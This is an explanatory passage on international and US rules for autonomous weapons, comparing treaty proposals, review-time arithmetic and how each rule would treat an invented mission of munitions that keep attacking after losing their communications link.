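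States that consider existing law sufficient have a reasonable case. The law of war applies to every weapon, and a commander already breaks it by sending munitions into a place where the munitions can't distinguish soldiers from farmers. A detailed treaty could be out of date within a few years, or could ban a weapon more accurate than the bombs an army would use instead. These states may also fear that an enemy would sign the treaty and cheat, since an inspector can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for approval.

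General duties leave the hard questions to each armed force, which weakens the case for relying on them. One army may decide that a working communications link is a feasible precaution while another decides that it is too easy to jam, and both can claim to be following the law. In 2021 the US proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which could at least have given states a common answer, but Human Rights Watch reports that it received little support.

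The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has recommended restrictions that include limits on targets, duration and area, and a requirement for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. Requiring timely intervention would rule out a stop control that works only after the munition has hit. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on immediate negotiations, and cited an October vote in which 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument.

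Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Before the conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. They argued that a few states had used the consensus rule to block progress, and that further delay would make limits harder to agree on. The coalition called the conference's result a "watered-down mandate".

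The campaigners instead want states to negotiate outside the convention, where no state would have a veto, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the US, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties, and a ban without them would leave out several of the states most likely to use autonomous weapons. It might still influence them, for instance if their allies refused to host or buy weapons that the treaty prohibited. Working inside the convention doesn't guarantee that they will join either, since each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

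Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the narrower proposal of a minimum time for human review before a strike. The added work would depend on the kind of target. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 targets that US forces claimed to have hit in a day in Iran would take 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 people. That is a small burden for a campaign of this size. For the 37,000 people on the Lavender list, five minutes each would take 385 shifts, compared with 26 at the reported 20 seconds. The delay might be a reason to shorten the list.

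A rule that sets a minimum review time would also have to specify what reviewers check, such as a recent image from a second source. It would need an exception for missile defence.

### Which rules would forbid a launch without a link?

Suppose the commander of the invented mission expects jamming and sets the 12 munitions to keep choosing and attacking targets if the link fails. The link fails at minute 10, and for the next 30 minutes nobody can call off an attack in an area where people live.

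| Rule | Whom it binds | Would it forbid the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, time and area limits | US forces | No, if officials have approved the weapon for such missions |
| US "governable" principle | US forces | Possibly, if operators must be able to deactivate munitions in flight |
| Political Declaration and NATO principles | Nobody legally | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Law of war | All states | Only if the commander expects unlawful harm or has a feasible, safer option |
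| China's "unacceptable" category | Nobody | Probably not, because the munitions don't learn or attack indiscriminately |
| Red Cross proposal | Nobody yet | Probably, because timely intervention is impossible |
| Stop Killer Robots proposal | Nobody yet | Probably, if loss of the link means loss of meaningful control |
| Review Conference mandate | Nobody using a weapon | No |

Whether the US can launch the munitions depends on how officials read the "governable" principle. On a strict reading, it can't, because it expects to lose the ability to deactivate them. On a looser reading, the munitions only need a working receiver at launch. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so the approving officials would at least have to consider what happens when the link fails. They could still decide that the area and time limits give enough protection.

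The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking targets that an operator hadn't already chosen if they lost contact. The 2023 version has no direct equivalent. The rule wouldn't have stopped the invented mission, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons, and munitions that search for a type of vehicle count as autonomous. It would have applied if the commander had sent them after one particular column of launchers and the software had switched to other vehicles once the link failed.

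The 2023 version covers that case through its categories. A weapon meant to choose its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs the senior review. The practical difference may be small, since officials could also have approved such a weapon under the 2012 rules. But designers could read the old rule as a plain instruction, while the new one depends on someone recognising that the weapon has changed category.

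A US commander can already make the directive stricter for one mission by adding a constraint to the orders. The directive requires a weapon to stay within the operational constraints that the commander intends, or else end the engagement or obtain an operator's input. If the orders say "attack only while the operator can intervene", a munition that loses its link can neither meet that constraint nor obtain an operator's input, so it has to hold fire. Without the constraint, the same munition can keep attacking until minute 40. The states drafting an instrument by 2028 could make the constraint compulsory for weapons that search inhabited land and leave it optional for a ship's defences against missiles.
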